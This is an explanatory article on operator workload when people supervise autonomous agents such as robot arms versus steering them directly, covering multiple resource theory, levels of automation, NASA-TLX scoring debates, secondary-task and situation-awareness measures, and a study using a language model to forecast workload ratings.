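# Operator workload when supervising autonomous agents and when controlling them directly

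## Workload, supervision and direct control

Operator workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up, and it depends a good deal on how the person runs the machine. An operator who needs a robot arm to pick up a rock and drop it in a tray can steer the gripper with a joystick the whole way, slowing it near the rock, correcting its drift and closing it at the right moment. This is *direct control*, in which the human commands each movement. The operator can instead point at the rock and watch while software plans a path and moves the arm, keeping one hand near the stop button. This is *supervisory control*, in which the machine acts by itself while the human sets goals, watches and intervenes. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment on two arrangements very similar to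 these.

Supervising an autonomous agent may often be less work than controlling it directly. But Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017), in *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, warn that monitoring has its own demands, which can sometimes exceed those of direct control. The same question arises with drones, power stations and software agents. Only experiments can settle when supervision reduces mental effort and by how much, and reading them requires some vocabulary.

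### Demand against capacity

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of workload, but most definitions in use share a core. *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, a paper on indexing workload continuously during a task, collects several and identifies that core as the relation between what a task demands and what a person can supply. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Human Mental Workload* and proposed a fuller definition. As *Modeling Cognitive Load as a Self-Supervised Brain Rate with Electroencephalography* quotes it, workload is the degree to which a task activates a finite pool of resources over time, and it depends on both outside circumstances and the operator's characteristics.

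Workload can change while the task stays the same. The international standard ISO 10075-1, which *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* explains, separates *mental stress* from *mental strain*. Mental stress is the total of outside influences on a person's mind. The term is neutral, so even a well-lit control room counts as part of it. Mental strain is the immediate effect on the individual, which varies with ability, experience and ways of coping.

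Workload gets confused with effort, attention, fatigue and situation awareness. Effort is what the operator chooses to put in. An operator can stop trying during a very demanding joystick task, and then demand is high, effort is low and the task fails. Attention is where the operator's capacity goes, and much of it can go to the wrong screen. Fatigue is a change in the operator, so the same steering may take a bigger share of capacity in the fourth hour than in the first. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. An operator who looks out of the window while the arm works has a very low workload and almost no situation awareness.

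Performance is the easiest thing to confuse with workload because it is the easiest to see. Imagine two operators who each use a robot arm to put a rock in a tray in thirty seconds without touching the sides. One has steered arms for ten years and uses perhaps 40% of their capacity, while the other started last week and uses 90%. These percentages are invented, since capacity can't be read directly. The two operators perform equally well, but if a warning light comes on, the beginner has little capacity left to deal with it.

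Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), describes two regions of demand. When demand is below the limit of what the operator can supply, the operator has *residual capacity* for the unexpected, and performance can stay level while workload climbs. When demand exceeds that limit, performance breaks down. Human factors researchers call the boundary the "red line". Wickens lists the lack of a single scale of demand on which to mark it among the field's unsolved problems. Hooey and colleagues note that long stretches with too little to do can make operators complacent, and that nobody has an objective boundary for underload either.

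### Why some tasks collide

The definition so far treats capacity as one pool. Daniel Kahneman's 1973 book on attention did much the same, describing a general supply of mental effort that all tasks draw on. Kahneman conceded that this didn't account for some interference between tasks, which seemed to depend on which mental mechanisms the tasks used as well as on how hard they were. Wickens, whom the book had inspired as a graduate student, reviewed more than fifty studies of people doing two things at once, partly to find cases in which making one task harder didn't affect the other. If capacity were a single pool, this shouldn't happen, because the harder task would leave less capacity for the other.

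The result was *multiple resource theory*. Two tasks interfere most when they need the same resources, and Wickens separates resources along four dimensions:

- Stages of processing. Perceiving and thinking use different resources from selecting and carrying out an action.
- Codes. Spatial work, such as judging a distance, uses different resources from work with words.
- Modalities. Hearing uses different perceptual resources from seeing.
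- Visual channels. Focal vision reads text and recognises objects. Ambient vision takes in the whole visual field and handles orientation and movement, which is how a driver can glance down and still hold the lane.

A second task adds to workload even when it uses different resources from the first. Listening and looking still compete for the perceptual resources they share, and for language resources if both involve language.

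The theory comes with a simple calculation. Each of two tasks gets a demand score: 0 if it is automatic for the person, 1 if easy, 2 if difficult. The pair then gets a conflict score from 0 to 4, according to how far the tasks overlap on the four dimensions. The predicted interference is the sum:

interference = demand of task A + demand of task B + conflict (range 0 to 8)

Now apply it to the arm. Suppose steering is difficult and watching is easy, and suppose the operator also has an easy second job. That job is either checking the needles on a panel of gauges (visual, spatial, needing focal vision) or answering a colleague on the radio (heard and spoken). One plausible scoring goes like this:

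| Work with the arm | Second job | Demand | Conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by joystick | Gauges | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Pointing and watching | Gauges | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Steering by joystick | Radio | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Pointing and watching | Radio | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Removing the joystick lowers the score by one point, while moving the second task from the eyes to the ears lowers it by three. The one-point reduction depends entirely on the assumption that watching is easy. If the operator has to judge from a poor camera image whether a slippery rock will stay in the gripper, watching is difficult too, and by this calculation the reduction disappears.

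This tool is crude, so its exact numbers are not reliable. For example, the scores don't reflect that steering occupies the hand continuously while watching leaves it free. They also can't show which of the two tasks will suffer, because that depends on which one the operator protects. Wickens intends such models for comparing arrangements and does not think they can certify any arrangement as acceptable. He adds that the theory is useful only when several tasks together overload a person. It has little to contribute when an operator is responsible for one arm, has no other task and has capacity to spare.

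Hooey and colleagues divide mental workload into perceptual load, information-processing load and response load. This division suggests that response load should fall the most when the human stops steering. In a common form of direct control, the position of the stick sets the arm's speed, so the operator has to ease off in time to stop at the right place. In the handbook chapter *Telerobotics*, Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016) say that basic versions of this can take considerable effort just to reach a target and hold it. A supervisor no longer has to do this work. The perceptual load mostly stays, because a supervisor who means to catch a bad grasp has to look at the same gripper through the same camera. Information-processing load could rise or fall, because the operator no longer works out how to move but does have to work out what the software is doing and whether it is about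 to fail.

### From the joystick to the supervisor

Niemeyer and colleagues describe a spectrum with direct control at one end, where the operator gets no automated help, and supervisory control at the other. Between them is *shared control*, which combines human and machine inputs while the task is under way. In one proposal for surgery, the robot tracks a beating heart and adds the heart's motion to the surgeon's commands, so the surgeon works on what looks like a still organ. Another kind of help is a "virtual fixture", a software barrier or guide that pushes back against the operator's hand as a ruler does against a pencil.

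Some shared control has an exact formula. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust*, set the commanded position of a robot arm's tip to

u = γ·u_r + (1 − γ)·u_h

where u_r is the position that the robot's own controller asks for, u_h is the position that the human's hand asks for, and γ (gamma) runs from 0, all human, to 1, all robot. At γ = 0.8, a hand movement that would shift the commanded position by ten centimetres under full human control shifts it by two.

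A supervisor gives an agent goals occasionally, whereas an operator who shares control with a machine still inputs movements continuously, however much the machine contributes. In robotics, the original reason for supervisory control had little to do with reducing the operator's workload. Niemeyer and colleagues trace the idea to the 1960s and the problem of signal delay. For example, commands take minutes to reach a rover on Mars, so nobody can steer it by joystick. The human instead defines where the rover should go, and the rover drives itself there.

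Thomas Sheridan, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, based the term on an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, staff turn them into detailed actions, and summaries come back. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, break the human's part into a cycle of five functions:

1. Plan: decide what the computer should do, and when it should stop.
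2. Teach: put the plan into the computer. (The 1984 report calls this step "instructing"; "teaching" is Sheridan's later word.)
3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation to see that it is satisfactory, and make small adjustments while it continues.
4. Intervene: break into the automatic operation to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency by hand.
5. Learn: draw on the experience to plan better next time.

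The steps repeat at different speeds. The operator alternates quickly between watching and adjusting, returns from intervening to teaching at longer intervals, and applies what was learned to planning more slowly still. Not all of this needs sophisticated machinery. In one of the report's examples, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the button to reopen the closing doors, monitoring and intervening in about a second. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's behaviour as "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor". This description fits the prediction from multiple resource theory fairly well.

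They also point to trust as a source of load, which the arithmetic above leaves out. An operator who doubts the automation may spend a lot of time checking its low-level workings, even if the doubt is unfounded. Past some point the operator would rather do the job by hand, and may be quicker at it. Two supervisors with the same arm and the same rock could therefore have quite different workloads, because one trusts the gripper to hold and the other doesn't.

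### Stages and levels of automation

"Supervisory control" still covers a wide range of machines. The usual vocabulary for telling them apart comes from Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, whose 2000 paper *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* splits automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A machine can do a lot at one stage and little at another. For how much it does, the paper uses a ten-point scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The scale applies most naturally to decisions and actions:

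1. The computer gives no help, and the human does everything.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if its own program calls for that.
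10. It selects and acts with no human involvement.

In one version of the rock example, the cameras send plain video that the operator has to search, so acquiring information involves little automation. Software outlines every rock within reach, which automates a fair amount of the analysis. The operator picks a rock, the software displays one path to it, and the arm moves when the operator presses "approve". That puts the choice of path at level 5. The arm then makes the whole movement without help, so the action stage is highly automated.

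If a three-second countdown replaces the approval button, the arm moves when the countdown ends unless the operator cancels. This raises the choice of path from level 5 to level 6 and saves the operator one button press. But the operator now has only three seconds to judge the path, instead of as long as needed. A higher level of automation can plausibly mean a higher workload, at least for those three seconds.

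Researchers dispute how much the levels can predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions do not match real-life observations. The scale is safer for describing a machine than for predicting how it will affect its operator.

### The parts of the supervisor's job

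For studying workload, "monitor" and "intervene" are too coarse, because the work they cover is so mixed. It comes apart into five pieces.

Watching an autonomous agent is mostly a perceptual task, and the operator's vigilance may fade over a long, uneventful shift. Deciding whether to step in requires judgement. If a robot's gripper slows down beside a rock, for example, the operator has to work out whether it is stuck or moving slowly as a precaution, usually under time pressure.

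An operator who takes over from an autonomous system has to find out where the arm is, how fast it is moving and what it was about to do, which someone already controlling it by joystick would know. The joystick and the arm may also be in different positions when control passes. Niemeyer and colleagues give three ways to engage the two: the system moves one to match the other, the operator does so by hand, or the system connects them as they are and keeps track of the offset.

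To correct the software, the operator has to control the arm directly again, with the full response load, and may start from a worse position than they would have steered into themselves. The operator then has to hand control back. Because the rock has rolled and the old path is useless, this means giving the software a new target and watching long enough to confirm that the arm is moving toward it.

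## Measuring workload by asking the operator

Most workload research relies on operators' reports of whether a task was hard, hurried or annoying. An operator who has just handed a robot arm back to its software can give such a report, but can't say what percentage of their capacity the job took. Researchers usually collect these reports with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that came out of NASA research in the 1980s. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988), treat workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance, so two people can do the same job and truthfully give different answers.

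### Six ratings and fifteen comparisons

When the task is over, the operator makes a mark on each of six lines:

- Mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and looking the task required.
- Physical demand: how much pushing, pulling, turning and controlling it required.
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure the pace created.
- Performance: how successful the operator thinks they were. This line runs from good to poor, so a low number means success.
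- Effort: how hard the operator had to work, mentally and physically, to do that well.
- Frustration: how insecure, irritated or stressed the operator felt, as opposed to content and relaxed.

Each mark becomes a number from 0 to 100, and the current form has ticks every five points. The operator then compares the six headings two at a time. There are 15 pairs, and in each pair the operator picks the heading that contributed more to the workload of this task. The number of times a heading wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight. With r for a rating and w for its weight, the overall score is

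weighted score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Hart and Staveland found that the ratings took less than a minute and the comparisons took no more than two minutes. Many researchers skip the comparisons anyway and use the *raw* score, the plain average of the six ratings.

Suppose an operator collects rocks with the arm, first by joystick and then by supervising, and gives these invented ratings:

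| | Direct control | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 60 |
| Physical demand | 70 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | 50 | 50 |
| Performance (low is good) | 40 | 20 |
| Effort | 60 | 50 |
| Frustration | 50 | 50 |
| Raw score | 55 | 40 |

The raw score is 15 points lower for supervision, but mental demand is 60 in both columns. Physical demand accounts for 10 of the 15 points, the operator's better opinion of their own performance for a little over 3, and effort for the rest. The lower total suggests that supervising leaves the operator freer to think about something else, but the mental demand rating doesn't support that. A study that compares the two arrangements therefore has to publish the six ratings as well as the total.

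### How much the scoring method matters

In an earlier version of Hart and Staveland's index, people weighted the headings by what "workload" meant to them in general. This made their scores more alike but no better at detecting changes in the task, so the 1988 version takes new weights for each type of task. Yet in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006), a survey of 550 studies, Hart writes that each person provides the weights once, at the start of a study, according to their personal definition of workload.

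For a comparison of steering and supervising, this isn't a small detail. Suppose the operator ranks the headings once, with mental demand first, then effort, temporal demand, frustration and performance, and physical demand last. Or suppose they rank them separately for each job, keeping that order for supervision but putting physical demand first for steering, followed by effort, mental demand, temporal demand, frustration and performance. The ratings in the table then produce quite different results:

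| Scoring method | Direct control | Supervision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, six ratings | 55 | 40 | 15 |
| Raw, without physical demand | 52 | 46 | 6 |
| Weighted, one ranking for both jobs | 55.3 | 51.3 | 4 |
| Weighted, a ranking for each job | 61.3 | 51.3 | 10 |

*Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* (Said, Gozdzik and colleagues, 2020) pooled 1,160 questionnaires from anaesthesia staff who had been reading patient monitors, and left out the physical demand rating because the work needed no physical effort. This makes sense when every condition is a monitoring task. But when one condition involves a joystick, leaving out physical demand removes the rating that supervision is most likely to improve.

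Experiments haven't settled whether the weights are worth collecting. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two scores, and the raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) calls the weighting obsolete. It cites an analysis by Thomas Nygren, who attributed the greater agreement between people to the averaging, not the weights. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) defends the full procedure, at least for online studies, on the grounds that modern survey software makes it quick. Researchers need to report which version they used, but often they don't. Babaei and colleagues examined 75 papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and found that 14 reported using the raw score, two reported using the weighted one, and most of the others didn't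 specify.

### What counts as high

A score of 55 is hard to interpret without other scores to compare it with. Babaei and colleagues report two sources of comparison scores. Morten Hertzum found an average of 42 across 556 papers, though it varied with the field, the technology and the region. Rebecca Grier found scores from 6.21 to 88.5 in 237 papers. Two of Grier's groups scored 12.0 and 14.8 while only waiting, so zero is not a realistic minimum for an idle supervisor.

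Researchers can make easy and hard versions of the same work with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a simplified flight simulator. The person keeps a target centred with a joystick, responds to warning lights and gauges, answers radio calls to their own call sign and runs a set of fuel pumps. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* (Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 experiments that used it. People reported more workload, on measures such as the NASA-TLX, when events came faster, when they had more tasks to do at once and when the tasks overlapped. The median pace was 3 events a minute in the easy versions and 23.5 in the hard ones.

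In three of these experiments, the computer did the joystick task in the easy version and the person did it in the hard version, which is close to the choice between supervision and direct control. But the other tasks also got busier in the hard version, so nobody can tell how much of the extra load came from the joystick. In one of the three, the lights and gauges went from 2 events a minute to 20.

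None of these figures marks the point where workload becomes too high. Hart thought the field was still a long way from a "redline" that would hold across different tasks, because people rate tasks relative to one another. When Hart and Staveland had people rate the same tasks on paper and on a computer, the computer ratings averaged 7 points higher, though the tasks ranked in nearly the same order of workload. If a study used paper for one arrangement and a computer for the other, the change of medium alone could produce about half of the 15-point difference in the example.

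### Whether the average means anything

The most fundamental criticism is that ratings may not be suitable for averaging. They may be *interval* data, where equal steps stand for equal amounts, or only *ordinal* data, where a higher number means more but nobody knows how much more. Averages of ordinal data can mislead. Suppose an operator rates one job 10 for frustration and 70 for effort, and another job 45 for both. The averages are 40 and 45, so the second job seems heavier. But if the ratings only express an order, the 70 could just as well be 90, which would raise the first job's average to 50 and make that job seem heavier.

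In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) found that the six ratings can usually pass as interval data for groups of people but are ordinal for individuals. They conclude that both weighted and raw combined scores are meaningless, and recommend analysing each rating separately. Babaei and colleagues add evidence from Steven Estes that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so the step from 3 to 4 on a scale may not reflect the same increase in workload as the step from 4 to 5. By the same reasoning, a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

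Hart and Staveland conceded in 1988 that their numbers might not be interval data, but defended them because the scores rose and fell with the difficulty of the task. In their validation study, six men did 13 kinds of task, including a simulated supervisory control job called POPCORN. Average workload ratings ranged from 47 to 73 across versions of POPCORN that differed in speed. Within each group of tasks, the six ratings together accounted for 78 to 90% of the variation in the men's single rating of overall workload. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), Velleman and Wilkinson argue more generally against letting labels such as "interval" decide which statistics a researcher may use. They say the practice ignores long-standing criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis.

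The practical defence is good enough for showing that one job is heavier than another, but it doesn't make 15 points a measured amount of workload. In the rock example, no rating is higher under supervision, so supervision comes out lighter however anyone stretches the scales, and only the size of the gain is in doubt. If supervision had lowered physical demand but raised mental demand, stretching the scales could change which arrangement came out lighter. We would expect this mixed pattern if supervisors trade steering for judgement, so the criticism is most serious when comparing supervision with direct control.

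Researchers disagree somewhat about the remedy. Bolton and colleagues want papers to report the six ratings without a total. Babaei and colleagues object to papers that compare the ratings and skip the total, since Hart and Staveland chose the six headings because they correlate with workload, and no single heading measures it. They also warn against treating "mental demand" as another name for mental workload. Publishing both the ratings and the total adds one line to a table and lets readers use whichever they trust.

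### What else gets into the answers

Performance is an odd component of a workload measure, because an operator can fail at an easy job or succeed at an exhausting one. It was also the weakest predictor of overall workload in the validation study. In a statistical model that predicted the overall rating from all six headings, performance had a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.38 for mental demand. The raw score nevertheless weights all six headings equally. The performance question is also ambiguous for supervisors. If the software drops the rock, a supervisor may blame the software and report doing well, or feel responsible and report doing badly.

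The direction of the line causes simpler mistakes. Hart and Staveland foresaw that people might take a high number to mean good performance, and *Tipping the Scales* (Taylor, 2026) confirms that the reversed line contributes to confusion and wrong answers. If the supervisor in the example misreads the line and marks 80 instead of 20, the raw score rises from 40 to 50, which removes two thirds of the advantage over direct control.

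Operators' memory also limits the accuracy of their ratings. Hart and Staveland note that people can directly report only what is still in short-term memory, where each moment of an experience replaces the last. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework by Bin Xie and Gavriel Salvendy that separates the workload at each instant from its peak, its average and its accumulated total. A rating at the end reflects all of these in unknown proportions. For example, a supervisor's load might be 20 for 28 minutes of a half-hour shift and 95 for the two minutes in which the gripper jams, an average of 25. Someone who steers at a steady 50 has twice the average load but about half the peak. A designer who cares about tiredness would prefer supervision, while one who cares about mistakes in an emergency might not, and one questionnaire at the end can't give both designers the information they need.

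Ratings may also reflect what people already believe about a task, as Hart and Staveland warn. They don't discuss beliefs about automation, but someone who assumes that an autonomous arm must be less work might rate it that way. Hart describes how a task can affect the rating of the next one, and how people adjust their use of the scale to the range of tasks in the experiment. Examples of easy and hard tasks at the start help with both problems, but are less likely to help with a belief about robots that every participant already holds.

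Operators also adapt when a job gets harder. They may put in more effort to keep up the same results, or lower their standards without saying so. For this reason, de Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, argue that researchers should combine ratings with task performance and bodily signals, although these measures often disagree with the ratings.

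### Whether the scale notices a harder task

The questionnaire can also miss large changes in difficulty. Babaei and colleagues tested it on 98 people who typed with a single key while the computer highlighted groups of letters in turn. Each group stayed lit for one second for half of the people, and for half a second for the rest. The faster version was harder, since people needed 11.81 steps of the highlight per character instead of 5.64. But the average raw score was 48 for the hard version and 52 for the easy one, a difference that was in the wrong direction and small enough to be due to chance.

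Each person in that experiment saw only one speed and had nothing to compare it with. Results look better when the same people do every version. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each do three versions of a computer task. In all three tasks they studied, both harder versions scored significantly higher than the basic one. Said and colleagues found that scores for reading patient monitors rose when they distracted the staff with arithmetic, which is some evidence that the questionnaire works for supervision as well as for direct control. A comparison of the two is much more convincing when every operator tries both.

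The scale's popularity is weak evidence of its quality. Kuo and colleagues cite a count of 522 CHI papers that used it between 2006 and 2024, including nearly a tenth of all CHI papers in 2024. Yet the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a page from a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, gives it 38% on a checklist of good practice in developing scales.

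### Other rating scales

The Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, or SWAT, is a long-standing alternative to the NASA-TLX. The operator rates time load, mental effort and psychological stress, each as low, medium or high. Before the experiment, each person sorts all 27 possible combinations from least to most workload, and a statistical method called conjoint analysis turns the order into a scale that runs up to 100. This answers part of the objection about arithmetic, because the distances on the scale come from the person's own judgements. Hart and Staveland, who were promoting the NASA-TLX, reply that three levels are too coarse and that the method needs the three factors to be independent, whereas in their data the factors rose and fell together.

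Other scales need only one answer. On the Bedford scale, which came from work with pilots, the operator takes two steps to reach a single rating of how much spare capacity was left. This is close to the definition of workload as a share of capacity, but it doesn't show where the load came from. Single-item effort scales, such as Fred Zijlstra's Rating Scale Mental Effort, are quicker still. Babaei and colleagues consider Zijlstra's scale unsuitable for measuring workload because it measures perceived effort, and an operator who gives up on a hard task exerts very little. Effort and workload may be hard to tell apart in ordinary conditions, since effort and overall workload had a correlation of 0.84 in Hart and Staveland's validation study.

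Researchers can detect brief peaks in workload, such as the two minutes in which the gripper jams, by asking the operator during the task. In the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, the operator answers a single question repeatedly, which shows how workload changes over time. Each question interrupts the operator, and the interruption is probably most disruptive during a takeover, when the operator has the least attention to spare. That is also when researchers most want an answer.

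Some questionnaires are designed to identify the kind of load. Those based on cognitive load theory, which comes from educational psychology, separate *intrinsic* load, which comes from the complexity of the material, from *extraneous* load, which comes from how it is presented. Some add *germane* load, the effort of learning. For a robot operator, an awkwardly shaped rock would add intrinsic load and a badly placed camera window would add extraneous load. The distinction helps a designer, who can move the window but not change the rock. Babaei and colleagues caution that cognitive load and mental workload are different concepts, and that nobody has yet established how far they overlap.

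The Multiple Resources Questionnaire follows Wickens's theory more closely. Each of its 17 items covers a particular process, such as short-term memory, hand movement or judging positions by eye. In principle, it could show steering load falling while visual load stays the same. But in the one-key typing experiment, neither it nor the NASA-TLX detected the difference in difficulty. The correlation between the two questionnaires was only 0.23, which is very low for scales meant to measure the same thing. Researchers therefore can't safely compare a NASA-TLX result from one study with a result on a different scale from another.

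### Forecasting ratings with simulated users

Kuo and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict NASA-TLX ratings before anyone did the task. They used three computer tasks, with 54 people on each: writing an email from an attached document, buying items from a mock shop, and questioning a chatbot to solve a mystery. Each task had a basic version, an intrinsically more complex version, and a version with extraneous nuisances, such as a shop that displayed product names only when the pointer was over them.

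The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the same versions under four sets of instructions, which told it to act as either an AI or a human and to either read the task materials or carry out the task. Acting as a human and carrying out the task worked best. The correlation with average human ratings was highest for the chatbot task, at 0.834. This figure covers all six headings together, so part of it may come from easy predictions, such as low physical demand for someone sitting at a computer.

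The forecasts were much worse in absolute terms. Converted to the usual 0–100 scale, the human score for the basic email task was about 48, and the forecast from the model's best method was about 10. A correction based on human scores reduces such errors, but it requires people to do the task first.

The model's ratings also differed from people's on which version of a task was harder. On the shop task, people rated the complex version about 26 and the version with nuisances about 33, while the model's best method produced ratings of 31 and 25. The model also reversed the human order on the email task, although people's ratings of the two versions differed only slightly. Both reversals occurred with all four sets of instructions, and the email reversal also occurred with Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5.

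Kuo and colleagues conclude that a simulated user may be able to detect whether a change makes a task harder, but may not reliably rank two different changes. Steering an arm and supervising it differ in several ways, and none of the three tasks they tested involved a robot or long periods of watching. For now, a simulated operator could help a designer find an annoying button before the first human trial, but it can't show whether supervision is less work than direct control.

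## Measuring workload by spare capacity, behaviour and body signals

Ratings depend on what operators remember and how they judge themselves. To avoid relying on either, a researcher can give the operator a second, simpler job, called a *secondary task*, and see how well they do it. Suppose steering the robot arm takes 70% of an operator's capacity and supervising it takes 40% (invented figures again). If the operator looks after the arm equally well in both cases, 30% is left for the secondary task when steering and 60% when supervising, so they should do the secondary task better when supervising.

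*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) explains that response times on a secondary task can reveal a change in load even when performance on the main task stays level. Another advantage is that time has a true zero, so 600 milliseconds is twice 300, although this doesn't necessarily mean the load is twice as high.

The method works only if the operator maintains performance on the main task. Someone who gets interested in the second task and lets the arm drift will seem to have plenty of spare capacity. Matthews and colleagues point out that researchers can't easily control how people divide their effort, especially in complex work. A secondary-task score therefore means little unless researchers also report performance on the main task.

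### The detection response task

The best-known version comes from research on cars. In the *detection response task*, a light, vibration or tone comes every three to five seconds, and the driver presses a button attached to a finger. The international standard for the method, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016), counts a press as a hit if it starts between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal. An earlier press is premature, and failing to press within the limit is a miss. The scores are the average response time and the proportion of hits. Researchers need both because the average includes only hits, so it could improve if an operator got so busy that the slowest responses turned into misses.

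*The Tactile Detection Response Task* (Young, Hsieh and Seaman) tested the vibrating version with an easy and a hard memory task. The hard task added 90 milliseconds to response times for 16 people in a laboratory and 135 milliseconds for 15 people on the road. Miss rates rose by only 4% and 5% respectively. Misses can be too rare to be useful. When the US road safety agency NHTSA compared several versions, some hit rates were insensitive to load because they were already close to the maximum.

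The signal has to suit the job. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, explain that drivers can miss a light on the dashboard because they are looking in a mirror. A light on a headband stays in view, but it still competes with everything else the driver has to see. Vibration and sound avoid this visual competition. A supervisor who looks back and forth between a robot and a screen could also miss a fixed light while looking away from it.

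The button is a bigger problem when one condition uses a joystick. ISO warns that when a job needs about one hand input a second or more, slow presses may come from competition for the hand rather than mental load. Steering with a joystick needs continuous hand inputs. If operators take 700 milliseconds to press the button while steering and 500 while supervising, part of the difference may be the time it takes to finish a correction with the stick. Matthews and colleagues describe the same uncertainty in a driving simulator, where people responded to beeps more slowly on bends. Bends may need more thought, or turning the wheel may interfere with pressing the button. The ISO standard covers tasks done alongside driving, such as phoning, but not moment-to-moment driving, so anyone who uses the button task to compare steering with supervising is adapting it.

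A secondary task that avoids the hands and eyes can instead underestimate workload. For example, an operator who answers tones by voice might keep answering quickly even when the visual load is close to its limit, because under multiple resource theory, listening and speaking compete relatively little with watching a gripper. Experimenters can address this by using a visual secondary task in some trials and a spoken one in others. If operators have more spare capacity on both tasks when supervising than when controlling directly, competition for the hand can't fully explain the difference.

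The task can also change the work it is supposed to measure. Stojmenova and Sodnik had people drive at a steady 130 km/h on a simulated motorway, with and without the signals. Speed varied more when drivers had to respond to lights or vibrations, and acceleration varied more with all three kinds of signal. Pupil size didn't change significantly, so that measure showed no added load. A vibration every few seconds might even help a supervisor stay awake on a quiet shift.

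### What the operator does

Researchers can also record what the operator already does, without adding a task. The simplest measure is the share of time the operator spends in control. An operator who takes the joystick six times in half an hour, for 30 seconds each, is in control for 10% of that time. An operator who takes it once for three minutes has the same share, but has to work out what the robot arm is doing only once. Researchers therefore need to report the number and length of interventions separately.

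Response time is the time between the agent going wrong and the operator acting. It includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and moving, so a supervisor whose hands are off the controls needs extra time to reach the stick. A quick response is also ambiguous, because the operator may have understood the situation or may not have thought about it.

Eye trackers record where the operator looks, for how long and how often. They can show that a supervisor hasn't looked at the gripper for a minute, but not whether a supervisor who did look was thinking about it. Long fixations, in which the eye stays almost still, can come from deep thought or from daydreaming.

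The number of interventions is the easiest of these measures to misread. If a supervisor rarely steps in, the agent may be doing well and the job may be light, or the supervisor may be missing its mistakes. An experiment in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference. Sixty people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats. Over three missions, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, and the operator accepted or rejected each one. Twelve suggestions were right and six were wrong. One group of 20 got only the suggestions, a second group of the same size also got the reason for each suggestion, and a third got both the reason and the age of the information behind it.

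The published averages allow a count of interventions, if each rejection counts as one:

| What the operator received | Rejections, out of 18 | Wrong suggestions rejected, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.8 | 2.95 |
| Suggestion and reason | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 4.2 | 3.45 |

People who got no reasons intervened least, but they also caught only about half of the agent's mistakes. Six of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions were in that group. A supervisor who falls asleep also makes no interventions, and Wright and colleagues lost three potential participants who did so during their sessions. A count of interventions is therefore informative only when compared with the number of times the supervisor should have intervened.

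Even a missed mistake doesn't prove inattention. In a related paper that used eye movements, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) concluded that operators who weren't given the agent's reasons were probably complacent, while those given the most information were more likely overwhelmed. Both groups missed mistakes, but a designer would need to give the complacent operators more to do and the overwhelmed operators less to read.

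### What the operator knows

Researchers can check whether a quiet supervisor is paying attention by asking about the situation. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by the engineer Mica Endsley, they freeze a simulation at moments the operator can't predict and blank the screens. The operator then answers questions on each part of situation awareness. For the robot arm, these might be "Where is the gripper?", "Is its path clear?" and "Will it reach the rock on this attempt?" The score is the proportion of answers that match the true state of the simulation.

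Freezing the task prevents the operator from looking up answers, but it interrupts the work and is rarely possible with a real robot. It also favours memory, because a supervisor who knows which dial to check and could find the answer in a second scores zero if they haven't memorised it.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), developed by the psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues, the operator answers questions while the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. The operator first gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts the question when ready. The delay before accepting measures workload, because a busy operator puts the question off. The time from hearing the question to answering it correctly measures awareness, because an operator who knows the answer, or where to find it, answers faster. However, each question is also a small secondary task, and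 asking about the gripper reminds the operator to look at it.

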